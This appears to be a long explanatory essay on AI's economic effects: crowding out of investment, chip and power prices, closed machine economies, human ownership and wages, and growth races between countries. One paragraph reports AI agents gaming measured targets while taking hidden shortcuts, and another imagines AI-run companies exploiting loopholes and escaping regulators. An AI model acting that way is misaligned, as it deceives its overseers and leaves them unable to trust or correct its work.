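Harris (2026) makes the case more broadly in *The Generational Force Hollowing Out the Economy*. She argues that AI takes so much land, talent, chips, building materials and money that it is "at least in part, causing" the economy's weakness (quoted in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*), and objects to the common view that AI is keeping a weak economy afloat. Her evidence includes a January report by Jason Thomas, head of research at the investment firm Carlyle, who thought data centres might come to absorb nearly all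 the private money available for new investment outside housing. This is plausible only if "new" investment excludes the replacement of worn-out assets, since AI still accounts for only about a tenth of business investment.

Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, told the Senate Banking Committee that the AI industry's turn to credit could "potentially" crowd out other investment and research. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she expects manufacturers to be affected most, because they need a lot of capital and already face tariffs. She also notes that small businesses have scaled back their investment plans, though this doesn't show that AI is the reason. Myers West worries that the market is betting on AI alone, and that if AI disappoints, the country will also have neglected the alternatives.

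Displacement isn't necessarily a loss, because a data centre may be worth more than the warehouse it replaces. Krugman doubts that investors' choices prove that it is worth more. He argues that recent tax changes subsidise data centres and that companies can make expensive mistakes with their own money, citing the $80 billion that Meta spent on its "metaverse" of virtual worlds.

### How much AI has raised interest rates

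Krugman's argument depends on AI having raised long-term interest rates, which have gone up. The rate on a 30-year mortgage rose from about 6% just before the Iran war to almost 7.3% at the beginning of October, according to Krugman's *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026). On a $500,000 loan, that adds $431 to the monthly payment. Krugman thinks AI's demand for funds is probably the biggest cause, and that the war and forced selling by indebted investors also contributed. A week earlier, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), he had written that he still had some doubts.

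The timing doesn't fit well. Housing construction was already falling in 2025, but some of the sharpest increases in interest rates came in September 2026, too late to have caused that fall. Rates were already high in 2025, but the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) attributes this to the long fight against inflation. The 2026 increases can explain at most a late part of the decline that Krugman traces back to 2023.

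Government borrowing, as well as AI, could explain higher interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite research suggesting that a worldwide surge in government debt and a productivity boom from AI are both likely to push up rates this decade. Krugman rules out fear of a government default as a cause, but government borrowing can raise rates without such fear because it uses up saving that others could have borrowed.

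The most useful estimate comes from Furman's *What If?*, which uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one that had no data centre boom. In the model, the boom and the accompanying rise in AI shares had raised the Federal Reserve's policy rate by about 0.35 percentage points by the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than the roughly 0.4 points added by the tariffs of 2025 and 2026. Furman warns that the model tends to produce small effects, partly because economists fitted it to calmer times, and that it handles supply chains and the financial system poorly.

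Much of AI's effect on other investment may come through shareholders rather than data centres. People who spend their gains from AI shares save less, which leaves less money for other borrowers. The economist Neil Dutta told Fortune (2025) that investors reward companies for announcing more AI spending, the companies then announce still more, and the rising stock market keeps interest rates high. If so, this autumn's fall in AI shares should have eased some of the pressure on interest rates.

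Economists at the Minneapolis Fed think other changes have largely offset the pressure from AI investment. Alisdair McKay notes that total private investment has been roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment fell as AI investment rose. Krugman would see this as evidence of crowding out. But the stable total is also consistent with housing having weakened for unrelated reasons, which would have freed money and workers for AI without interest rates having to rise much.

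McKay estimates that the five largest data centre investors' projected spending equals about 20% of American private investment, but that spending includes data centres abroad. The share is about 11% using Goldman Sachs' figure for spending in America.

Bond prices are a more direct test of Krugman's argument, and so far they don't support it. The asset manager PIMCO found that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI model releases since 2023. But investors mainly learn from a new model what AI can do, while Krugman's argument is about how much AI companies will borrow and spend. A Reuters columnist thinks the scale of that spending may have moved bonds more than this year's oil shock did.

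### How Goldman Sachs gets $10 billion

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle tried to measure crowding out one channel at a time. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* describes three channels.

AI competes with other technology for the same budgets. A company with a large bill for AI tokens may put off buying other software, and a hyperscaler may buy fewer ordinary servers. Rindels and Mericle think this has little effect on GDP because it only moves spending around. The shift also can't explain Krugman's chart, which counts both kinds of spending as technology.

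Data centres also compete for builders and their equipment. Axios gives no total for this channel.

The third channel is debt. AI companies have issued so many bonds that investors now want a higher return on other companies' bonds too. Rindels and Mericle estimate that this has raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and may have reduced investment outside AI by $10 billion. They conclude that commentators exaggerate both how much AI adds to growth and how much other investment it displaces.

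Their estimate isolates a cause, whereas Krugman compares two trends and attributes the whole divergence to AI. But the debt channel is only part of Krugman's argument. The estimate seems to cover the effect of AI bonds on other companies' bonds, which would leave out any rise in interest rates across the whole economy, including mortgage rates.

The study may also miss spending that doesn't involve debt. If Google pays for a data centre from its profits instead of buying back shares, its shareholders have less money to invest elsewhere, even though Google has issued no bonds. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres from profits. The study also came out before rates jumped in September.

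Crowding out can also occur without widening credit spreads. Amol Dhargalkar, managing partner of the advisory firm Chatham Financial, sees little crowding out so far because spreads are still fairly tight. But a credit spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a government, so it doesn't change if AI raises interest rates for both equally.

Goldman Sachs' figures can still show what would have to be true for Krugman's claim to hold. If an increase of 0.05 points cuts investment by $10 billion, each full point would cut it by $200 billion.

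| AI's effect on other companies' borrowing costs | Fall in their investment |
|---|---|
| 0.05 points (Goldman Sachs) | $10 billion |
| 0.35 points (as much as the policy rate rises in Furman's simulation) | $70 billion |
| 0.65 points (half the rise in mortgage rates from the eve of the war to October) | $130 billion |
| 1.3 points (all of that rise) | $260 billion |

These numbers are rough, because the effect may not be linear and companies take a year or more to change their plans. They also leave out home building, which reacts more strongly to interest rates. Even so, interest rates could account for the whole $230 billion only if AI had caused most of the recent increase in rates and investment had already adjusted to it. On Furman's estimate, AI's effect on interest rates would explain less than a third of the $230 billion, plus whatever it did to housing.

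AI investment probably displaces more than $10 billion of other investment, but much less than $230 billion. A figure around $100 billion would fit the evidence on interest rates, though nobody has measured the displacement directly. Shortages of inputs such as workers and power may add to the total, since a company that can borrow cheaply still can't build without them.

### Memory chips

The clearest price effect is on memory. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that AI demand has pushed up memory prices for about two years, making consumer electronics more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that price increases for data centre inputs and software have raised overall inflation.

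Everyone who buys a computer pays the higher prices. At the third quarter's rate of increase, a $900 laptop would cost about $1,020 a year later. A company with a fixed computer budget can buy fewer machines, so its real investment falls even though its spending doesn't. Technology's rising share of GDP in Krugman's chart therefore partly reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

Carmakers are hurt more by a shortage of memory than by a higher price. Memory is a small part of the cost of a car, but a missing chip can stop an assembly line. In 2021, car factories stood idle because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each.

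The gains from higher memory prices go to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so much of what American buyers lose is income for South Korea. Memory makers can fairly quickly switch production lines from ordinary memory to the kind that AI chips need, which is why laptop makers felt the shortage so soon. New factories take two or three years to build, and Carollo and colleagues expect that prices may rise further for a while because demand is growing faster than capacity. But high prices give the makers a reason to expand, and memory shortages have often ended in gluts. This kind of displacement will probably be temporary unless AI demand keeps growing faster than capacity.

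### Electricity

Regulated electricity bills can pass the cost of a data centre on to households that have nothing to do with it. American utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026). That would be roughly $230 per household if regulators approved all of it and households paid the whole amount, but businesses pay a large part. About one household in six was already behind on its utility bills early this year. Phenomenal World calls data centres one particularly noticeable cause of the higher costs. The war with Iran has also raised energy costs.

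A new data centre can raise or lower the price of electricity for everyone else. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so the grid cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours without needing new equipment, the grid cost falls to 8 cents. If the utility also has to spend an extra $50 million a year on lines and substations, and spreads that over all customers, the grid cost rises to 12 cents. Which happens depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on whether regulators make the data centre pay for the grid equipment it needs. In March 2026, the Trump administration and seven large AI companies issued a joint pledge to protect other customers.

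Fuel and power plants add a second cost. When demand rises, grid operators have to run more expensive plants, and in many regional markets the most expensive plant in use sets the price for all of them. Owners of existing plants gain without doing anything, and utilities gain because regulators usually let them earn a return on whatever they build.

Electricity supply responds slowly to demand. Developers can install solar panels and batteries within a year or two if they have a grid connection, but large gas turbines have long waiting lists and a major transmission line can take a decade. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate assumes 183 gigawatts of new American data centres by 2032. At full power all year, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours, more than a third of current US consumption. If companies try to build that much, a shortage of electricity could limit other investment for longer than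 the shortage of memory chips does. Lack of electricity has already held back house builders in West London.

AI investment has crowded in some other investment. Furman finds that construction of power facilities, including oil and gas, rose by 6% in the past year, while nearly all other construction outside data centres fell. Data centres probably account for some of that increase. But Singhal, Kortis and Mischke (2026) observe in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* that AI has yet to reshape investment in the wider industrial economy.

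### Builders and their equipment

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said in February that employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, couldn't hire heating and cooling technicians because data centres had taken them all (Axios, *How AI complicates things for the Fed*, 2026). Contractors prefer data centre work because its gross margins are more than twice as high as on projects outside technology, according to Rindels and Mericle.

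Data centre construction benefits electricians, technicians and contractors, while people who want a house, a shop or a factory pay more or wait. Workers can move between sites within weeks, so a single large project can quickly leave a small town short of them, and training a new electrician takes about four years. Krugman says that unemployment among skilled construction workers is very low and that restrictions on immigration have made the shortage worse, so data centres are not its only cause.

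Nationally, competition for builders can explain only part of the fall in other investment. Furman assumes that imports account for about 90% of the extra spending on computers, 80% of that on communications equipment and 10% of that on construction, or 75% overall. These shares imply that construction makes up less than a fifth of the extra spending, or at most about $80 billion a year. Even if each dollar of that construction displaced a dollar of other construction, it would explain only about a third of the $230 billion fall.

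The local effect can still be severe even if national figures barely change. A technician who leaves Cedar Rapids to work at a data centre can no longer repair the cooling system at a local hospital.

### Evidence that would narrow the gap

Economists could test Krugman's argument better by looking at bond yields on the days when hyperscalers announce their spending plans than on the days when AI models are released. If long-term government yields usually rise when a company such as Amazon raises its plan and fall when one cuts its plan, investors believe that AI spending affects interest rates. Companies report their results on the same days, so economists would have to separate the effect of a larger spending plan from the effect of good news about profits.

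Construction costs would help show whether a shortage of workers or a shortage of buyers is holding back home building. If data centres are taking workers away, home builders should be paying higher wages while building less. If buyers can't afford mortgages, home builders should be laying people off, and wages should stagnate. Interest rates are much the same across the country, so differences in home building between counties with many data centres and similar counties with few would mostly reflect competition for workers and power.

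If the American trade deficit widens as AI imports grow, foreigners will be paying for more of the AI boom, as they did for the investment boom of the 1990s. Other investment would then be less likely to shrink.

A slowdown in AI spending would be the most revealing test of whether it displaces other investment, but the cause of the slowdown matters. If AI shares crash, households will spend less, and inflation and interest rates may fall for that reason alone. Furman's model predicts that losing the data centre boom and the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year. A slowdown caused by late deliveries of power equipment would be a cleaner test, because it would postpone spending without making anyone much poorer. If data centres fell a year behind schedule and mortgage rates dropped while home building recovered, Krugman's estimate would look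 much more accurate than Goldman Sachs'.

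## Could an AI economy grow without human workers or customers?

An AI economy could function without people only if machines did nearly all the work and supplied one another with nearly everything. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines how ordinary business decisions might lead to such an economy.

Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customers drive their children to soccer. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an AI, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the company makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every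 company did the same, the economy could keep building mines, railways and factories without serving any people.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how a large company might replace its staff with AI, starting with the most junior. In their example, an AI does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most companies first stop hiring juniors, then use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs. Better AI later replaces the managers, and in a few companies the board replaces the executives. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, and they write that regulation, high costs, unions or sceptical investors could slow the whole process. AI could then take over investors' decisions too. Once it can pick the most profitable business plans by itself, a venture capitalist only collects the income.

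Alexander raises two objections to his own scenario. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel could trade with each other forever, but he doubts that anyone would set them up. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. A loop that serves nobody could therefore arise only by accident. He also thinks people will always be the "stockholders of last resort", because even a company owned by other companies ultimately belongs to somebody.

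The first objection explains why companies start, but companies can change customers later. A steel company founded to supply car makers will sell to robot makers if they pay more. The second objection is stronger, but it depends on people keeping their shares.

### How fast a closed loop could grow

The mathematician John von Neumann devised a model of an economy in which goods are used only to make more goods. Alexander's two companies are a simple version. Suppose one unit of steel makes 1.1 robots in a year, one robot makes 1.1 units of steel, and production uses up both inputs. If the companies start with 100 of each, they have 110 of each after one year and 121 after two, growing 10% a year without any consumers. The national accounts would record the extra steel and robots as investment, so GDP would rise too.

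If people receive 5% of the output, growth falls from 10% to 4.5%, because 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. Growth stops if they receive 9.1%, and the loop shrinks if they receive more. The same happens if the companies must trade away those shares of their output for things they can't make, such as spare parts or a technician's time. A closed loop therefore needs human customers only to the extent that it needs things people have.

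The two industries don't have to be equally productive. If a unit of steel makes *a* robots and a robot yields *b* units of steel, both stocks can grow by a factor of √(*ab*) a year. With *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 0.9, growth is about 8%, even though each robot yields less than one unit of steel. But if robots need repairs that only people can do, growth stops once every technician is busy.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, applies the same method to 398 American industries. It uses government data on what each industry buys, how much equipment it needs and how fast the equipment wears out. It then replaces every worker with AI running in a data centre and, for physical work, a $30,000 robot, and assumes no other technical progress. Allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, the economy could double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they can in an emergency, or in nine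 months if they never stopped. With a plausible amount of consumption, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

These growth rates apply to an economy that has already shifted heavily toward machinery, metals and construction, a shift that would take several years according to the analysis. Humanoid robots now cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and nobody has built one that can generally replace a factory worker. Even if robots and AI cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories running today's hours. Commenters worried more about advanced chips, because their production is complex and slow to expand. Chips are a small part of total capital in the analysis, but a shortage of them could still slow growth in the rest of the economy.

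The calculation assumes full automation, so it can't be used to predict whether full automation will happen, but it does show that growth doesn't physically require consumers. One commenter asked who would want a new car every other day, and another replied that the owners of the machines might be in an arms race or want to remake the world according to their ideology. In either case, the economy would still serve the owners' wishes, but not those of most people.

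### How people's share could shrink

The *human ownership share* is the fraction of the productive economy whose income belongs to people. It can fall even if nobody takes anything from them. In von Neumann's model, the return on wealth at maximum growth equals the growth rate, so if people spend part of their return instead of reinvesting it, their wealth grows more slowly than the economy.

The steel and robot companies show why. Suppose a robot costs *p* units of steel. Investing one unit of steel in making robots produces *a* robots, worth *ap* units of steel. Buying a robot to make steel produces *b* units for every *p* spent, a return of *b*/*p*. Investors move their money until the two returns are equal, so *ap* = *b*/*p* and the price is √(*b*/*a*). Either investment then multiplies wealth by √(*ab*), so wealth grows exactly as fast as the economy.

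In an economy growing at its maximum rate, an owner who reinvests everything keeps pace, and one who consumes a fraction *c* of their wealth each year falls behind at rate *c*. An owner who consumes 2% a year loses half their share of the economy in about 35 years (ln 2/0.02), whether the economy grows by 5% a year or 50%.

People as a group lose share only if somebody else consumes less. If people own everything, they own 100% however much they consume, and the economy just grows more slowly. The result therefore needs non-human owners, such as AI-run funds that reinvest all their income. The ratio of human to non-human wealth then falls at rate *c*. If people start with 90% of the economy and consume 2% of their wealth a year, their share declines slowly at first:

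| Years | Human ownership share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 35 | 82% |
| 70 | 69% |
| 110 | 50% |
| 200 | 14% |

People could still become much richer. If they earn a 10% return and consume 2% of their wealth each year, their wealth grows 8% a year, or about 16-fold in 35 years. A falling share would hurt them mainly if the other owners used their wealth to gain political control or to bid for things that both sides need.

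Fast growth might also lead people to consume more. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, ordinary consumption lowers the continuous growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, which means owners consume about 27% of their wealth annually. If human owners consumed at that rate and non-human owners consumed nothing, the ratio of human to non-human wealth would halve about every two and a half years.

Alexander imagines a philanthropist who endows an automated charity for mathematical research. He thinks that if the charity held 0.1% of the world's wealth, the economy would still mostly serve people. But if it reinvested everything while people consumed 2% of their wealth each year, it would own more than they did after about 345 years. If it also spent 2% of its wealth each year, on mathematicians, its share would not grow.

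The human share of wealth does not fall if people, after counting wages, taxes and transfers, deplete their wealth no faster than non-human owners do. A government could arrange this by taxing non-human wealth annually and giving all the revenue to people. If people have no wages and consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, a tax rate of *c* times the human share keeps that share constant. For example, if people own half the economy and consume 2% of their wealth, the tax rate is 1%. People lose 2% to consumption and gain 1% from the tax, while the other owners lose 1%, so the wealth of both groups grows at the same rate.

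A high human share wouldn't protect people who own nothing. The economist Philip Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for instance, America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, partly because they could hire better money managers. If this pattern continued in an AI economy, humans could own all of it while most individuals owned almost none.

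AI systems can't legally own property today. A charitable foundation can hold shares that belong to no individual, but people have to run it. The human share is therefore close to 100% if pension funds, governments and foundations count as human. It could fall if the law let AI own assets, or if people remained the legal owners but lost real control over what their companies did with the profits.

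### What people would earn

Most people live mainly on wages, so wages in an AI economy matter more to them than the share of capital that people own. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which enough computing power can do any job. He is a Yale economist and has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* work, without which the economy can't keep growing, and *supplementary* work, without which it can. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, whereas live theatre probably isn't. As computing power grows, the economy has to expand all the bottlenecks together. People can't supply ever more hours, so machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. Output then becomes linear in compute. In the case where all work is a bottleneck,

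Y = A(Q + H).

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all its workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to do the same job. More compute raises total output but doesn't change this wage.

For example, take 1,000 workers, each of whom could be replaced by ten units of compute, and let each unit produce $5,000 a year:

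| Units of compute | Total output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | $550 million | $50,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | $5.05 billion | $50,000 | 1% |

People may keep some supplementary jobs because automating them isn't worth the compute, but that also keeps their wages below the cost of automation. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does science. In that case, his equations imply that wages keep rising with technology, but output rises faster, so workers' share of output still goes to zero.

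The transition could be smooth or rough for workers. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but software limits automation, wages in an occupation can fall suddenly when AI learns the last task that still required a person.

Restrepo's most encouraging result is that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the AI economy has to offer them at least as much. But this holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would also need land, energy and raw materials, and would have to compete with AI companies for them.

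*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight H100 chips rents for about $140,000 a year and could replace about 130 office workers. Replacing each worker would then cost about $1,100 a year, compared with the $70,000 a year the paper assumes for a human. The true cost could be far higher or lower, because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Chips that could do this much work would also rent for more until manufacturers caught up with demand.

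People whose wages fell to $1,100 could live as well as before if everything they bought also became about 65 times cheaper. Prices could conceivably fall that far for software, legal advice and perhaps haircuts by robots, whose costs would be mostly labour and equipment. A flat in London is much less likely to become that cheap, because most of its cost is land.

Anton Korinek, one of the economists who went to Anthropic on leave this year, expects wages to rise at first and then collapse. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he describes a simulation in which automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable until machines can do about 80% of all tasks. After that, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and most of the income goes to capital. The 80% threshold depends on his assumptions and isn't a forecast.

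Some economists find reassurance in comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that this isn't enough to guarantee people a living. Comparative advantage implies that people will still have useful work to do, but it doesn't determine how much that work will pay. An employer who can get an hour of the same work from an AI for 50 cents won't pay a person $10, and a person can't live on 50 cents an hour if food and rent cost what they do now.

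### Competition for land and energy

If AI companies earn much more from land and electricity than people can pay for them, the companies will outbid people for both, even if they aren't hostile to them. House builders in West London, for example, are waiting for grid connections, although nobody meant to hurt them.

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) uses this point to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. That share might not make them rich if most of the growth is in things they can't eat and other users bid up the price of food. The paper compares this with the role of biofuels in recent famines, when people who needed crops for food had to compete with demand for car fuel.

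Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $5,000 of it on food and energy. Its income then doubles to $100,000 while the economy grows a hundredfold, and competition for land makes food and energy 20 times as expensive. The same food and energy would now cost $100,000, the household's entire income. That income could buy far more computing than before, but the household would have nothing left to spend on it after paying for food and energy.

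How fast machines use up spare land depends on how fast the economy grows. If machines occupied 1% of the usable land and the area they needed doubled every 2.2 years, they would need all of it in about 15 years. Better technology, such as solar panels that produce more power per hectare, could slow this down. AI companies could also use deserts, where nobody grows food. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit how far wages could fall.

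He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise in his model, even excluding income from compute. This may be enough for a farmer who owns a field, because higher land prices make the farmer richer, but it doesn't help a tenant who owns nothing. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise find that wages may rise or fall depending on natural resources and on how output grows as the economy adds labour and capital.

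### Work that might stay human

Two kinds of work could keep people in the economy: tasks that machines can't do, and services that customers want from a person.

If even one essential task resists automation, people keep a strong position. Korinek gives the example of a product that takes 100 steps. A company that automates 99 of them can't produce more without more people for the last one. In practice it can often redesign the product, but the remaining workers would still be valuable, as the few chip engineers and grid technicians are today. He estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive, so AI that can think but not handle objects couldn't do most of the work. Such AI would also make robots extremely profitable, which would draw investment into automating physical work.

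*A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* rejects the claim that labour's share of income could fall to zero, arguing that people would keep competitive advantages in some jobs even after transformative AI (TAI) had spread through the economy. It still expects large job losses. *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021) shows why a supply of such jobs might not be enough. In its model, there can always be industries that machines haven't yet reached, and workers can keep moving to them. But if rich people keep dividing their spending among goods in roughly fixed proportions, demand for human work grows too slowly and labour's share vanishes anyway. Owners of capital also have an advantage because they can buy more machines, while workers can't multiply their own skilled labour in the same way.

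The result reverses if people eventually have enough machine-made goods and keep wanting human ones. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which consumers get satisfaction from capital goods *K* and human labour *L*:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Labour's share of spending rises as *K* grows, even though machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. Each additional machine-made good is worth less than the last, and prices depend on the value of the last unit. With *L* fixed at 1, labour's share is 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. The machines become so productive that their goods are almost free, and people spend nearly all their money on each other's work.

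Restrepo reaches the opposite conclusion mainly because he thinks enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI matched the best therapists in the world. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects people to care more about relationships, status and exclusivity as they get richer, which would bring human workers back into production. There is no economy where AI does everything else against which to test either view. The closest evidence would be how the pay of human therapists, teachers and musicians changes as AI versions become good and cheap.

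Even if Imas is right, his argument covers only what people buy. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Imas and Trammell, discusses a human economy beside a machine-only one. In this scenario, people pay human baristas and dancers, but machines have no reason to buy human services because it makes no difference to them whether a human does the work. People also spend some of their money on automated goods, which moves it into the machine economy.

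Because of that outflow, people need an income from outside. Suppose they receive $100 in dividends from the machine economy and spend 90% of their total income on each other's services. Their income settles at $1,000, of which $900 is wages, and they spend $100 on machine-made goods. Even the wages depend on the dividends. If the dividends stop, people can still exchange services such as haircuts, but they can't buy food from the machine economy, unless they have land of their own or something else to sell to it.

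### Taxes, public ownership and the law

Governments could provide that outside income. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that when output grows much faster than wages, the winners could in principle compensate everyone else and still be better off, but it warns that this may be politically difficult.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas prefers a fund that gives people a stake in capital's growing share of income. He thinks it would keep demand strong and do less harm to innovation than a tax on AI companies. Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have large public funds. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income from the owners' gains, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

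The type of payment affects how much of the economy humans own. People who spend an annual grant live better that year but own no more at the end of it. A public fund that buys shares and reinvests part of the income preserves human ownership and is harder for later governments to cancel than a grant. The fund is also cheaper to start early, while AI companies are worth a small fraction of what believers in superintelligence expect. But taxpayers lose money if the boom ends in a crash.

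Taxing AI profits is harder for a country that imports its AI, because much of the profit goes abroad as licence fees and a tax on residents' wealth doesn't reach the foreign owners. The country would have to tax the fees themselves, which the exporting country might oppose.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would keep protecting people who no longer produced anything. They compare AI with oil in countries whose rulers rely on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. Today's governments have an incentive to keep workers healthy and educated because they tax what those workers earn. That incentive would weaken if most tax revenue came from data centres. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, and governments to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change.

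The comparison with oil also shows that the outcome isn't fixed. Alaska pays residents a dividend from its oil money because voters could demand one. People who have a vote but no wages can still tax the owners of machines, as retired people do today through public pensions. The danger is greater where citizens already have little power, or if companies come to control the police, the media or lawmaking.

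Alexander also worries about enforcement. An AI-run company that maximises profit would look for loopholes in every rule, and one running on computers in many countries might have no headquarters that a regulator could close. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises economists for applying standard economics to a world with AGI. The calculations of the human ownership share have this weakness because they assume that courts will still protect a small shareholder when nearly all the wealth belongs to someone else.

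### Growth that doesn't reach people

Output can stop tracking people's welfare even without a closed machine economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that GDP does not measure how income is distributed. GDP rises when companies spend more on surveillance or on repairing the damage from cyberattacks, and when people start paying a platform for care that a family used to provide for free. AI could make these gaps between output and welfare much larger, though none of them is unique to AI.

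*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a more specific danger, which it calls a "Hollow Economy". The cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of checking the result, so AI agents do a growing amount of unverified work. They learn to do well on whatever people measure and take shortcuts elsewhere, leaving security flaws and bad data throughout the economy. The paper's examples include Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

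The agents also use resources themselves. If output rises from 100 to 150 while the agents' own use rises from 5 to 70, the economy appears to grow by half, but the amount left for human consumption and new investment falls from 95 to 80. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also describes a stable outcome in which output grows fast enough to cover the agents' use and greatly increase human consumption. Which outcome occurs depends on how well people can check the agents' work.

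Imas treats growth and welfare as separate questions for the same reason. Output could grow while changes in who gets the income leave most people worse off, or it could shrink and leave them better off if the gains were shared well. GDP alone would not distinguish these cases, so economists would also need data on typical household consumption, life expectancy and free time.

### What today's investment shows

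Current spending resembles a von Neumann economy in one respect, which is that the four largest spenders reinvested about nine tenths of their operating cash flow in the year to September 2026. But that cash came from advertisers, shoppers and cloud customers. Frontier developers also need paying customers, or investors who expect them to gain paying customers.

AI companies also buy from and invest in one another, so money circulates among them, but production still depends on people to design the chips, run the factories, mine the copper and build the data centres. The AI boom has increased demand for many of these workers.

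*The Agentic Economy* (2026) reviews figures on AI adoption, investment, robots and electricity use, and concludes that work is moving between occupations rather than simply disappearing. One would expect this early in either scenario. In Korinek's simulation, wages rise for a long time before they collapse, so good wages now are weak evidence about what happens at full automation.

The number of chips is a poor measure of how close such an economy is. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would fill 2.5 million eight-chip servers. If each server could replace 130 workers, together they could replace about 325 million people, roughly twice the American workforce. They have replaced far fewer, so either the estimate of what a chip can do is much too high or the necessary software and robots don't exist yet. Buying more chips wouldn't by itself solve either problem.

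Better evidence would come from the physical supply chain. If each new gigawatt of data centres took far fewer hours of human work, including the hours spent in chip factories, mines and power stations, production would be moving toward self-sufficiency. Nobody seems to publish the hours of work per gigawatt yet, but government statisticians could estimate them from the same tables that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses. They could also estimate the share of AI companies' sales that goes to other AI companies. A high share with unchanged labour needs would suggest an investment boom. If labour needs also fell by half every few years, the real economy would start to resemble the example of the steel and robot companies.

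## Could one company or country outgrow the rest?

If AI takes over most production, the new factories and data centres will still be located in some country and owned by someone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has since simulated a similar contest between two rivals.

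### Growth that speeds up with size

The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. If both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once machines can do nearly all work, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. He describes the result with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

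where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, don't trade or copy each other, and the larger one grows by 3% a year at first.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share | Leader's share if both always grow by 3% |
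|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 4% | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 8% | 69% | 60% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 86% | 60% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 98% | 60% |

The follower is on the same path as the leader, always about 17 years behind. The faster they grow, the larger the leader's output is relative to the follower's. In a similar example from the Forethought essay's notes, a country that is 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in those 14 years, so the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

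The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, so growth would have to level off before then. The leader's final share depends on how fast growth gets before it levels off.

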